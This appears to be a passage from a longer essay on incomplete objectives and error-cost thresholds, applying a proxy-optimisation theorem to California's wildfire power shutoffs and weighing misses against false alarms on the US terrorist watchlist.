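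Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Let *s* be a state of the world, *U*(*s*) the person's utility and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 the resource constraint. Suppose that, for every level *u*, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set. Loosely, this means that the world cannot change very far in any direction without becoming either impossible or worse than *u*. Then for any *u*, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever optimisation method the robot uses. Without compactness, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit without this guaranteed loss.

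The theorem doesn't apply if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, because every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. It also doesn't apply if the person can keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revisions can produce steady improvement, as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. At each revision, the person lists the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. In the table, that would mean adding supply to the objective before *r* fell below *f*.

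Unlike the robot, real utilities do not pursue fire safety without limit, which would mean switching off the grid for good. They make money by selling electricity and cut it only when conditions pass a threshold. For utilities, the theorem shows that supply suffers more the harder they pursue fire safety, but not by how much. An objective that includes only fire safety gives them no reason to stop at the right point. The theorem also concerns a single person's values, whereas in California the people a shutoff saves from a fire may not be the people who lose power.

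### A duty older than the fires

Utilities had used preventive shutoffs long before 2019, though rarely. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) traces them to a 2003 programme at Southern California Edison, which feared that its lines would ignite trees killed by bark beetles. Edison used the programme once, cutting off about 4,000 customers around Idyllwild for 26 hours.

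After severe fires in Southern California in 2007, San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) proposed to cut power whenever the weather made fires especially likely. It also asked the Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, to exempt it from liability for any damage the shutoffs caused. In September 2009 the Commission refused both requests because SDG&E had not shown that its plan would do more good than harm. The Commission detailed the harms: phones would fail, preventing emergency calls; people who rely on electric medical equipment would be in danger; and traffic lights would go dark.

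Several items on the list would increase the danger from fire. Water pumps without backup power could not supply firefighters, evacuation notices might not arrive, and portable generators start fires. So a utility that ignores these effects of a shutoff can misjudge the fire risk it is trying to reduce.

The Commission said there was a "strong presumption that power should remain on". Any future shutoff plan would need a cost-benefit analysis showing that the plan would reduce the number of fires overall and that its benefits would outweigh the burdens on customers. In January 2012 the Commission extended this requirement to all private utilities. Three months later it told SDG&E to use shutoffs only as a last resort and to report on each one within ten business days. In 2018 it applied those rules to the other companies.

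The fires of 2017 and 2018 therefore did not create a gap in the rules. SDG&E's first plan is closer to what the argument predicts, since it followed a disaster and left out the harm of losing power. But an outside body that could reject the plan caught the omission before the plan took effect.

### Two million disconnections

By 2019 the utilities had strong reasons to fear another fire. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had filed for bankruptcy after its equipment started fires that killed more than 100 people (Taxin and Weber, 2026, *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*). It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over one of them, the Camp Fire of November 2018, which destroyed the town of Paradise. Edison paid $2.2 billion to settle insurance claims from the Woolsey Fire of the same month. California courts can make a utility pay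 for property that its lines burn even if it was not negligent. In June 2019 the Commission opened an investigation into PG&E's part in the 2017 and 2018 fires. The investigation ended the next year in penalties of $2.137 billion. YubaNet reported that commissioners had added $262 million to the proposed settlement, citing the pervasive violations and the loss of life.

Between 2 October and 26 November 2019, the three utilities carried out thirteen shutoffs. They cut power to 2,153,906 customer accounts, counting an account each time it lost power. Of these, 76,978 belonged to customers who needed electricity for medical reasons. An account usually covers a household or a business, so the number of people affected was higher. PG&E was responsible for 90% of the accounts cut off. Its largest shutoff, in late October, affected 967,700 accounts in 30 counties. Edison, which serves a similar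 number of people, cut off about 183,000 accounts over the whole period. PG&E may have used shutoffs more because it had the worst recent disaster and was trying harder to avoid another, but the two companies' weather, terrain and equipment also differ.

The Commission's safety staff found no comprehensive list of the risks to the public in the reports that the utilities had filed after each shutoff. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, asked PG&E and SDG&E how they had decided that the benefits outweighed those risks, and concluded that neither company had done a cost-benefit analysis or had any working papers. The utilities replied that they had weighed the risks. Edison cited its work with county emergency offices, and SDG&E said it had balanced the chance of a fire against customers' inconvenience and hardship. The utilities also argued that the Commission's latest guidelines,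 issued in May 2019, had left them too little time to prepare.

The Commission rejected the argument about time because the duty to weigh both harms was already a decade old. In its June 2021 decision, it found that all three companies had concentrated on wildfire risk and largely failed to identify the risks of cutting power, even obvious ones to schoolchildren and people who depend on medical devices. Missing paperwork doesn't prove that nobody at the utilities thought about these people. The Commission said the utilities might have cut off fewer customers if they had done a proper analysis, but it didn't identify particular shutoffs that this would have prevented.

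The Commission made the three utilities give up the revenue from electricity they did not sell during future shutoffs, although a utility can normally raise its rates later to recover authorised revenue that it failed to collect. This measure would continue until they could demonstrate that they had become better at identifying, weighing and reporting the harm to the public (California Public Utilities Commission, 2021). The Commission preferred it to a fine because it accepted that some shutoffs were necessary and wanted the incentive to last.

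The incentive is small. PG&E estimated its unsold electricity in 2019 at $13.8 million, or about $7 for each account it cut off that autumn. The charge also depends on how much electricity a customer would have used, not on how badly they needed it, so a ventilator counts no more than a hot tub that draws the same power. PG&E's unsold electricity had already fallen to $4.9 million in 2020, before the remedy existed, so the remedy can't explain that drop. A separate penalty for PG&E's conduct in the same shutoffs was larger, at $106 million, but that included $86 million in bill credits the company had already given customers.

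The evidence gives the premise considerable support. Utilities already left the harm of losing power out of their planning before the fires, but shutoffs were rare, so the omission mattered little. After the fires, utilities pursued fire safety much harder, and the omitted harm grew enormously, as one would expect from the theorem. But nobody knows how many fires the shutoffs prevented, so it is unclear which row of the table California had reached by November 2019.

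### How PG&E decides now

PG&E's current rule is far more explicit. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) describes it in an account of a shutoff on 15 July 2026. For local distribution lines, the company divides its territory into cells of 0.7 square kilometres and checks the forecast for each cell against these minimum fire conditions:

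- sustained wind above 19 miles an hour;
- relative humidity below 30%;
- moisture below 9% in fine dead vegetation and below 12% in thicker dead vegetation;
- a satellite measure of how green the vegetation is below 0.36;
- a probability above 0.20 that a fire, once started, would become catastrophic.

PG&E also considers warnings from federal forecasters. If the minimum conditions hold, it asks how likely its lines are to start a fire. One machine-learning model estimates the chance that weather will cause an outage, such as when a branch brings down a wire. It draws on about 650,000 past outages. Another model estimates the chance that an outage will ignite something. PG&E multiplies the two:

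P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition given an outage)

Suppose an outage has a 2% chance of happening and one outage in 100 starts a fire. The probability of ignition is then 0.0002. If a quarter of such fires would become catastrophic, the probability of a catastrophic fire is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. PG&E combines its own estimates in the same way to produce a catastrophic-fire score, and a score above 6 on the company's scale triggers a shutoff.

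There are two other triggers. The first is an eight-hour fire simulation in which the fire exceeds limits of about 0.4 miles an hour for spread and ten feet for flame height. PG&E may then cut the power even if its lines are unlikely to fail, because its models are poor at predicting accidents such as an animal touching a wire. The second is a dangerous tree or faulty equipment that inspectors have reported and crews have not yet dealt with. The company also requires the danger to cover more than 140 cells, or about 98 square kilometres.

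According to PG&E's flowchart, any one trigger is enough once the minimum conditions hold. The same report states that no single threshold requires a shutoff. Both can be true if the triggers determine which circuits enter the plan and people make the final decision. A senior officer makes that decision on the advice of the lead meteorologist. Even so, each extra trigger can only add circuits to the plan, which reduces the chance of missing a dangerous line but increases the chance of cutting off people's power needlessly.

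Up to this point, the calculation includes only accidental outages that might start a fire. PG&E later accounts for the people it would deliberately leave without power, using a risk-benefit tool it introduced to meet the Commission's requirements. For each circuit in the plan, the tool divides the estimated benefit of preventing a wildfire by the estimated harm of the shutoff. A ratio above one supports cutting the power.

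For wildfires, the tool estimates deaths and financial losses from the people and buildings in the path of simulated fires. For shutoffs, it uses the number of customers and the length of the outage to estimate deaths, based on rates from earlier shutoffs and from large blackouts such as the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. It then adds the loss of supply and the financial cost, and gives extra weight to customers at greater risk, including those with medical needs. PG&E has thus put a value on the harm from shutoffs, which the utilities left out in 2019.

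### A worked shutoff

Invented figures show how much difference this can make. A windstorm threatens a circuit with 5,000 customers. The line has a one in 2,000 chance of starting a catastrophic fire, which would do $2 billion of damage. A shutoff would last 30 hours and cost each customer an average of $10 an hour.

- Expected loss from fire if the power stays on: 0.0005 × $2 billion = $1 million.
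- Loss from the shutoff: 5,000 × 30 × $10 = $1.5 million.

Suppose the utility follows a fire-only rule and cuts power whenever the chance of a catastrophic fire exceeds one in 10,000. It would cut the power in this case. Under a rule that counts losses from both the fire and the shutoff, the power would stay on, because the benefit of cutting it is only about 0.67 times the harm.

The fuller rule still favours a shutoff in some cases. With 1,000 customers, the shutoff would cost only $300,000 and would be worthwhile. In effect, the fuller rule replaces a fixed threshold with one that depends on how many people would lose power, for how long and at what cost to them. A shutoff becomes worthwhile when the chance of a fire passes 0.00075 for 5,000 customers, or 0.00015 for 1,000.

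Counting only the utility's own finances gives a third answer. If the utility must pay for the fire but loses only about $7 of revenue per customer, the shutoff costs it $35,000. It gains from cutting the power whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about one in 57,000, compared with one in 1,333 for the public as a whole. Insurance and the expense of running a shutoff would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. The utility's desire to avoid blame could widen it.

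The fuller rule's answer also depends heavily on its details. The $10 an hour is a guess, and any figure below $6.67 would reverse the answer. An average also hides large differences between customers, some of whom would only miss an evening of television while others may die without an oxygen machine. Some customers might have lost power in the storm anyway, and the rule shouldn't count those outages as harm from the shutoff. Los Angeles's city-owned utility doesn't use preventive shutoffs, but according to a California State Assembly document, about 155,000 of its customers, roughly a tenth, were without power during the fires of January 2025. Wind and fire had damaged equipment, and crews had cut some lines to help firefighters. If a tenth of the 5,000 customers in the example would have lost power regardless, the cost attributable to the shutoff is $1.35 million.

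PG&E's tool also scales losses non-linearly, which could reverse the result. One very large loss counts for more than many small ones with the same total. If the scaling doubled the weight of the $2 billion fire and left the shutoff's cost unchanged, the expected loss from fire would rise to $2 million and the power would go off. One argument for this scaling is that a fire that destroys a whole town takes people's homes and jobs at the same time, along with the neighbours who would have helped them. But the harm from a shutoff is scattered by nature, so the scaling systematically favours cutting the power, even though a death from failed medical equipment at home is no less serious for being isolated.

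It is also unclear how far the tool accounts for the chance that no fire starts. PG&E's list of inputs includes the simulated consequences of a fire but not the probability of ignition. That probability may enter the calculation elsewhere. If it doesn't, the tool compares an outage that is sure to happen with a fire that might not, and the ratio in the example rises from 0.67 to more than 1,300.

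Finally, the ratio isn't binding. PG&E's lead meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the tool estimates that it would do more harm than the fire. The company says this is because an eight-hour simulation can greatly understate a fire that burns for days. This worry is sensible, but it justifies departing from the ratio only in favour of a shutoff. A longer simulation would be a better remedy, because people might also use the override out of ordinary caution.

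### The shutoff of 15 July 2026

PG&E's forecasters noticed an unusual pattern of dry north-westerly wind on 13 July 2026. Two days later the company cut power to 5,186 customers in eight counties. Of these, 151 were on the medical baseline programme for people who need electricity for health reasons. The forecast changed so quickly that PG&E missed its deadline for giving emergency services and other partners 48 to 72 hours' notice, and 16 customers received no warning. The wind eased the next morning, and everyone had power again within 24 hours of the all-clear.

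The tool's ratio was above one for all 24 distribution circuits in the plan and for one of the two transmission lines. The other line had no customers and no wildfire data. So the ratio supported the shutoffs that the fire triggers had already selected, and no customers kept their power because of it. That might be because the triggers select only very dangerous circuits, or because the tool favours shutoffs, and it is impossible to tell which from a single event. A record of every circuit whose ratio fell below one, and of what the meteorologist then recommended, would be much more informative.

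When crews inspected the lines before restoring power, they found no wind damage and no hazards such as branches hanging on wires. This is weak evidence that the shutoff was unnecessary, because even a well-justified shutoff will usually turn out not to have prevented a fire. The line in the worked example, for instance, would have started no fire in 1,999 of 2,000 storms. But PG&E's inspections do give the company some evidence of what would have happened if it had not acted, which the council with the barrier at the ford lacks. Over many shutoffs, the share of lines with damage could show whether the thresholds are too low.

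The most encouraging figure from July is the number of additional customers whose power PG&E says it avoided cutting, about 22,784, or more than four times as many as it disconnected. One customer in Lockwood, who uses a wheelchair and keeps large animals, told the company that leaving home would not have been feasible. PG&E's methods for avoiding shutoffs include isolating short sections of line, rerouting power and bringing in temporary generators. These methods come close to the case in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply, because they hold the supply of power roughly constant while the utility pursues fire safety. For the customers who keep their power, they matter more than the ratio, which would have justified the July shutoff with or without them.

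### What a live line can cost

The Eaton Fire is the obvious counterargument. It began in the foothills above Altadena, near Los Angeles, on the evening of 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. After an 18-month investigation, the County of Los Angeles Fire Department (2026) announced in August 2026 that electricity had arced on an out-of-service Edison tower and ignited dry vegetation below. The Palisades Fire, which burned at the same time on the other side of the city, was separate. Prosecutors say a man started it with a lighter, but a trial ended without a verdict in June 2026.

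Southern California Edison's shutoffs that January were the largest in the history of its programme and, by the company's count, affected 363,196 customers. But Edison did not shut off the transmission lines in Eaton Canyon, which carry high-voltage power over long distances. The company usually considered cutting power to such lines only in winds of 60 to 80 miles an hour, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. At about 6 p.m., minutes before the first report of the fire, the weather service recorded a gust of 59 miles an hour at an Edison monitoring site at the southern end of the canyon. Earlier that day, residents had phoned the company and begged it to turn off the power around Altadena, according to another report in the Los Angeles Times (2025).

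It is less certain how an idle tower came to arc. Before the county published its findings, Van Derbeken reported that investigators suspected the wind had pushed a live line close enough to electrify the idle one. Southern California Edison (2025) told the regulator that a fault on a distant line had briefly raised the current in four live lines in the canyon, though within their design limits. After the county's announcement, Edison's chief executive still maintained that nobody may ever know exactly how the fire began (Stone, 2026, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*). A company spokeswoman added that "ignition is different from spread" and that many factors had made the fire so large. If the live lines did electrify the idle one, shutting off power to them would have prevented the fire.

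The worked example's $2 billion loss may be far too low for a fire like Eaton. If losses averaged $1 million for each of 9,000 buildings, they would total $9 billion before counting any deaths. At the same 0.0005 chance, the expected loss from leaving the power on would be $4.5 million, three times the cost of the shutoff, so the fuller rule would also cut the power. But transmission lines usually serve many more than 5,000 customers. With 15,000 customers, the shutoff would cost as much as the expected fire loss.

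The fire is a good argument against setting the threshold for shutting off transmission lines too high, but a much weaker one for leaving the harm of shutoffs out of the objective. Edison said the wind had not reached its threshold, not that it had kept the lines on out of concern for customers. A rule that considered only fire risk would also have left the lines on if it used the same threshold. More frequent weather measurements, which state officials had been urging Edison to take since 2022, might have helped.

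The idle tower also shows that safety and supply don't always conflict. An idle line serves no customers, so a utility can take it down without cutting off anyone's power. In the robot's world, by contrast, resources are fully used and every gain in safety reduces supply.

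## Error costs and thresholds: terrorist watchlists

When a power company chooses the wind speed at which it shuts off its lines, it implicitly judges how much worse a fire is than a blackout, even if it never makes that comparison explicitly. Anyone who knows a system's threshold can work out how much worse one kind of error would have to be than the other to justify it. This is a useful way to examine the American terrorist watchlist, because officials keep many of its details secret and widened it within months of a failed attack.

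### From error costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a person is a real threat, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. If officials flag the person, they do needless harm only if the person is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If they leave the person alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is therefore better when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

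which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, the probability at which Taggart and Wilke's residents wanted the school to close. For terrorism, the threshold should be much lower. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anyone whose probability is above 1/1,001, or about one in 1,000. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in 100,000. Complete probability neglect would mean a threshold of zero.

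The formula assumes that a flag prevents the whole harm. If a search finds only half of all bombs, flagging a bomber avoids half of C_miss, and the threshold roughly doubles. The threshold also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose a miss is a million times as bad as a needless search, and wrongly barring someone from flying is 1,000 times as bad as that search. Then a one-in-a-million chance that someone is a bomber is enough to justify searching them, but barring them requires a chance of about one in 1,000.

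### A hundred threats among ten million people

Suppose 10 million people travel and 100 of them are real threats. A screening rule that catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else produces 99 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged person in 100 is a threat. If officials loosen the rule after an attack so that it catches 99.9% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces about one more true flag and 90,000 more false ones.

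The last two columns of the table give the total cost of all errors, with one false alarm as the unit.

| | True flags | False flags | Cost if a miss = 1,000 false alarms | Cost if a miss = 100,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Original rule | 99 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Loosened rule | 99.9 | 100,000 | 100,100 | 110,000 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the loosened rule is slightly worse than no screening at all. It becomes as good as the original rule only when a miss is 100,000 times as bad. The change should be judged by the people it adds, of whom only about one in 100,000 is a threat. An official could still truthfully defend the loosened rule by saying that one in every 1,000 people it flags is a real threat, but that average includes the people the original rule already flagged.

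The same arithmetic applies to any search for a rare danger, including an AI company's search for users who might be planning violence. But it makes watchlists look worse than they are, because intelligence agencies start from tips, intercepted messages and investigations rather than picking names at random from the travelling public. Threats are much more common among the people these sources turn up. Better information can therefore reduce misses without adding false alarms, which a lower threshold can't do.

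### From twelve lists to one

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, nine federal agencies kept twelve separate watchlists, according to a 2003 count by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda, but nobody passed their names to the aviation authority, whose own no-fly list contained twelve people. In September 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the agencies to consolidate their lists. The FBI's Threat Screening Center, as it is now called, is responsible for the combined list.

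Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people for the list. The National Counterterrorism Center reviews nominations connected with international terrorism, the FBI handles domestic cases, and the Screening Center accepts or rejects each name. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion, which is not expressed as a probability. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), the nominating agency needs specific information that, taken with all the circumstances, makes it reasonable to suspect that the person is, has been, or intends to be involved in terrorism.

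The watchlist uses rule-based screening rather than machine learning. People wrote the criteria, analysts apply them, and computers mostly compare travellers' details with the records.

The list has several parts with different consequences. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, describes how each part affects US persons (citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents).

| Part of the list | Who is on it | Possible effects on US persons |
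|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People under reasonable suspicion who also pose a threat to aircraft, the homeland or US government sites abroad, or who could carry out a violent act of terrorism | They cannot board flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | People under reasonable suspicion who also meet secret criteria | Extra airport screening, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
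| Expanded Selectee List | People under reasonable suspicion | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People under reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Watchlist exceptions | Associates of suspects who are not themselves under reasonable suspicion | Loss of fast-track airport screening; closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

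This arrangement broadly follows the threshold formula, since the harshest measure requires the strongest case. But agencies also consult the list for passports, security clearances, firearms checks and traffic stops. A false alarm therefore does more harm than its effects at the airport alone would suggest, because one wrong record can affect a person in many places.

### Two ways to flag the wrong person

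A mistaken match occurs when an airline or a computer wrongly identifies a traveller as a listed person with a similar name, while a mistaken listing occurs when the traveller is correctly matched to a record that shouldn't be on the watchlist.

In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form, ticked the wrong boxes and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. The agent discovered the mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013, and the government did not tell her about it until a judge ordered it to after a trial. Her record was wrong from the start, so no choice of threshold would have helped her.

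The Justice Department's inspector general found that such mistakes were common. In 2007, auditors tested 105 records that had already passed the Screening Center's quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. In 2009, a few months before the attack that led officials to widen the list, an audit found that the FBI had failed to nominate 15% of the terrorism suspects in the sample. In 8% of the closed cases reviewed, the bureau had also failed to remove people as its rules required. More careful record-keeping would have reduced both misses and false alarms.

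### The missed bomber of December 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a hidden explosive on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012) lists what the government already knew. On 18 November his father had told officers at the US embassy in Nigeria that he might have come under the influence of extremists based in Yemen. Two days later the State Department cabled the warning to intelligence and law enforcement officials, but did not give its source. By 23 November Abdulmutallab was in the classified database that supplies most of the watchlist's names. Analysts decided the information about him did not meet the standard for the watchlist, and he kept his visa.

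The official inquiries offered two explanations for this miss. The White House review emphasised that the government had enough information but never put it together. Agencies held other reports about Abdulmutallab in databases that nobody searched. If so, the analysts underestimated the danger, and the remedy was better searching. The Senate intelligence committee added that agencies may have interpreted the standard too rigidly, which would mean the threshold was too high in practice. The first explanation seems stronger. Few parents report their own son to a foreign embassy, so an analyst who knew the source of the warning and had seen the other reports could probably have listed him under the old standard.

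The government nevertheless changed both how it searched and its standard for listing someone. New guidance took effect in July 2010. Its text is secret, but Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post that December that a single tip could now be enough to list someone if officials found it credible. If that had been the practice a year earlier, the father's warning might have been enough. According to GAO, the drafters also emphasised quality checks and protections for civil liberties, so they still took false alarms into account.

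Before the guidance was final, agencies had already gone back through their databases and moved people onto the stricter parts of the list. When they finished, the number of US persons on the No Fly List had more than doubled, while the number on the Selectee List had risen by about 10%. GAO's public report gives no totals, but press reports suggest the scale. The No Fly List held fewer than 4,000 people before the attack and 47,000 in August 2013, according to documents The Intercept published in 2014. Over the same period, the Selectee List grew only from about 14,000 to 16,000.

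Surprisingly, the harsher list grew much faster. If officials had only become more cautious about doubtful cases, then under the threshold formula they would have searched more people and barred few. One innocent explanation is that the attack revealed a capable group in Yemen and made some existing suspects look much more dangerous. GAO says that agencies acted on new intelligence and checked that each person met the criteria. Outsiders can't see that intelligence, so they can't tell how much of the growth came from better estimates of danger and how much from a greater fear of missing someone.

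### A reversal on airline screening

Officials' reasoning is easier to follow for airline screening. In 2007 airlines checked passengers only against the No Fly and Selectee lists. GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2007) recommended that the Department of Homeland Security assess the risk of ignoring the watchlist's other records. The department replied that using more of them would raise mistaken matches to "unjustifiable proportions" without "a measurable increase in security". After the December 2009 attack, the department proposed routinely checking passengers against more of the watchlist. Senior officials approved, and the checks were fully in place by April 2011.

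Part of the department's objection no longer applied by then. Airlines had done their own matching, with varying success, and did not have to collect passengers' dates of birth or gender. Under a programme called Secure Flight, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the matching and required both details. If a listed man shares his name with 200 other travellers, his date of birth will rule out nearly all of them. The TSA could therefore check more records without producing a large number of mistaken matches. It also did not use the entire list, because some records were too incomplete to match reliably, and it reported few extra matches each day.

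Better matching does not address the other part of the objection, that wider checks would not measurably improve security. GAO found no agency that routinely measured whether the checks improved security. The attack may have changed officials' view of how much the extra checks were worth, perhaps rightly, but they published no estimate of the gain.

The FBI, by contrast, did not widen the system that police officers use. It had kept some records out of that system to stop officers detaining people over mistaken matches, and it argued that needless detentions would damage its own investigations. GAO pressed the FBI to assess the risk. During the review that followed the attack, FBI officials presented figures to show that few listed people were in the United States and that most of those had already passed through visa and border checks, and GAO accepted this. The attack therefore led to wider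 screening of the kind that had failed to stop it, while the FBI, which expected false alarms to harm its work, kept its narrower practice.

Agencies that had helped write the July 2010 guidance also told GAO that they had agreed to it without knowing how it would affect them. Nominations had begun to rise that February, and by May the Counterterrorism Center had more than it could process. It didn't clear most of the backlog until October 2011. Some Americans abroad could not board flights home, even though the government generally has to admit citizens who reach the border. The government had to devise procedures for bringing them back. GAO asked the president's homeland security adviser to ensure that somebody routinely assessed such effects. A White House committee had started such work in 2011, but officials gave GAO no details.

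### What the list has prevented

Supporters of the No Fly List can point to arrests such as that of Faisal Shahzad, who left a car bomb in Times Square, New York, in May 2010. The bomb failed to explode, and two days after the attempt investigators identified him and added him to the list. The airline hadn't checked the latest update and let him board a flight to Dubai, but border officers noticed his name on the passenger list and arrested him before take-off. The No Fly List helped circulate a fugitive's name quickly. But he was added only after the attempted bombing, so his arrest doesn't show that a lower threshold for suspicion works.

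Some of the list's benefits are difficult to observe. After the 2009 attack, border officials began assessing suspects before departure at every foreign airport with direct flights to the United States, and they kept hundreds more listed foreigners off planes. The State Department revoked hundreds of visas. Some of those people may have been dangerous, but when a would-be attacker never gets a visa, there is no evidence that an attack was prevented. The number of people turned away can't be used as a count of attacks prevented either, because it includes every false alarm.

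Removing people from the watchlist has risks too. The FBI put Omar Mateen on it in 2013 while investigating him, and took him off the next year when it closed the case. In June 2016 he murdered 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Staying on the list would not have barred him from buying his guns, but it might have alerted the FBI to the purchase. Any rule that removes people when the evidence no longer justifies listing them will eventually remove someone who goes on to kill, and the official who signed the removal will have to explain it.

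### What error costs would justify the widening

The cost of wrongly listing someone depends heavily on what officials do to the people they list, as some rough figures show. Flight 253 carried nearly 300 people, so at $10 million a life, its destruction would have cost about $3 billion, leaving aside wider economic damage. A needless search might cost a traveller $50 in time and indignity, while a wrongful place on the No Fly List might cost $100,000 in lost work and missed family events over the years it lasts.

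- A search is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 60 million chance of preventing such a bombing.
- A flying ban is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 30,000 chance of preventing one.

These figures make it easy to justify searching people on slight suspicion, because they imply that officials could be wrong about nearly everyone they searched and still do more good than harm.

For flying bans, a threshold of one in 30,000 is too low because it assumes that officials would otherwise do nothing, when they could search the person instead. If a search would stop nine bombings in ten, a ban prevents only the one in ten that a search would miss, so it saves an expected $300 million per would-be bomber rather than $3 billion. The threshold for a ban then rises to about one in 3,000, and it would rise further if airport searches improved.

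The same method gives a rough test of the growth in the No Fly List. Suppose that a few of the roughly 43,000 people added by 2013 were bombers, and that the rest were harmless and lost $100,000 each. The total loss would be about $4.3 billion. Compared with doing nothing, the growth would pay for itself if it prevented one or two bombings on the scale of Flight 253. Compared with searching the same people, it would have to stop one or two bombers whom a search would have missed. But most people on the list are foreigners, and many of them may never have meant to fly to the United States, so the true cost is probably much lower and the growth could well have been justified.

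The calculation leaves out who bears the burden. When a queue takes two minutes longer, nearly everyone in it shares the delay and gets some safety in return. Someone on the No Fly List loses far more than any one traveller gains, receives no compensation and may never learn why. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan in 2010, told him he was on the list and offered to help him get off it if he became an informant. He spent years abroad before the government took him off the list in 2016. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again. The government has never publicly said what it suspected him of, so his listing may have been a false alarm or a justified precaution.

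### How often the list is wrong

To replace these invented figures with real ones, the government would have to know how many harmless people are on the list and how many attacks the list prevents. The complaints system gives a little evidence about the former. From December 2021 to September 2023, US persons sent about 20,000 complaints to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. According to GAO's 2025 report, only 289 had anything to do with the watchlist, and these had the following outcomes:

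- 171 people saw no change;
- 88 came off the list;
- 21 had never been on it and were victims of a mistaken match;
- 9 moved to a less restrictive part of the list.

Of the 268 who were on the list, officials removed or downgraded 97, or 36%. That proportion is high, but it doesn't measure how many listed Americans are there wrongly. People with a strong case may be more likely to complain, and officials may remove someone because circumstances have changed rather than because the original decision was mistaken. People who don't know they are listed are also unlikely to ask for a review, so a wrong record may go unchallenged for years.

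The government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is listed. Officials argue that suspects who knew could destroy evidence, change their behaviour or work out who had informed on them. Americans on the No Fly List are an exception. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* recounts that the department now tells them their status, after a court ruled that the old procedure violated due process. Few people use the further stages of review that this change opened up. In the period GAO examined, nine people asked why they were listed. One was moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight were still waiting.

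In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, published the fullest public account of the list so far. It counted about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites media reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023, but the board's figure is more reliable because it could examine classified material. The board also found that only nine of 370 people who had complained in 2022 were on the list. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's figures, presumably because the two bodies counted different sets of complaints. By both counts, most people who blame the watchlist for trouble at an airport are mistaken.

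The board also asked the government to develop measures of whether the list works. GAO had made a similar request in 2012, so the widening of 2010 had lasted more than fourteen years without a published test of its benefits, though officials could have provided one with the new edition of the guidance in 2023. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* argued that the findings called for much deeper reform. One board member, Beth Williams, dissented on whether to give listed people notice. Days after the report came out, President Trump removed the other three members. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that Williams was still the only member in April 2026 and quoted a critic who said the board was no longer independent.

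### Pressure on the list in 2026

GAO's January 2026 report describes a gap in the information officials need to correct the list. When a police officer stops someone who may be on it, the officer is supposed to call the Screening Center, which confirms the match and can update the record. In four states, 12 of the 26 law enforcement agencies GAO asked said their officers did not call consistently. The FBI agreed to find out how common the problem is. A House bill, reproduced by the tracking site Bill Sponsor, would require Homeland Security to check its nominations for errors and audit those of US persons every year. Such audits could have caught a mistake like the one that put Ibrahim on the list, but they would not show whether reasonable suspicion is the right threshold.

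On 30 September 2026 a pilot allegedly tried to crash FlyDubai Flight 1703, and al-Qaeda has since urged others to attack airliners. O'Connor (2026), in *Terrorism threats add to Americans' air travel concerns this holiday season*, reports that federal agencies sent airlines a precautionary advisory, while Homeland Security said it knew of no credible threat to American aviation. O'Connor mentions no change to the watchlist. Leaving the threshold for listing people unchanged would make sense, because a lower one would not help stop a lone attacker about whom the government has no information.

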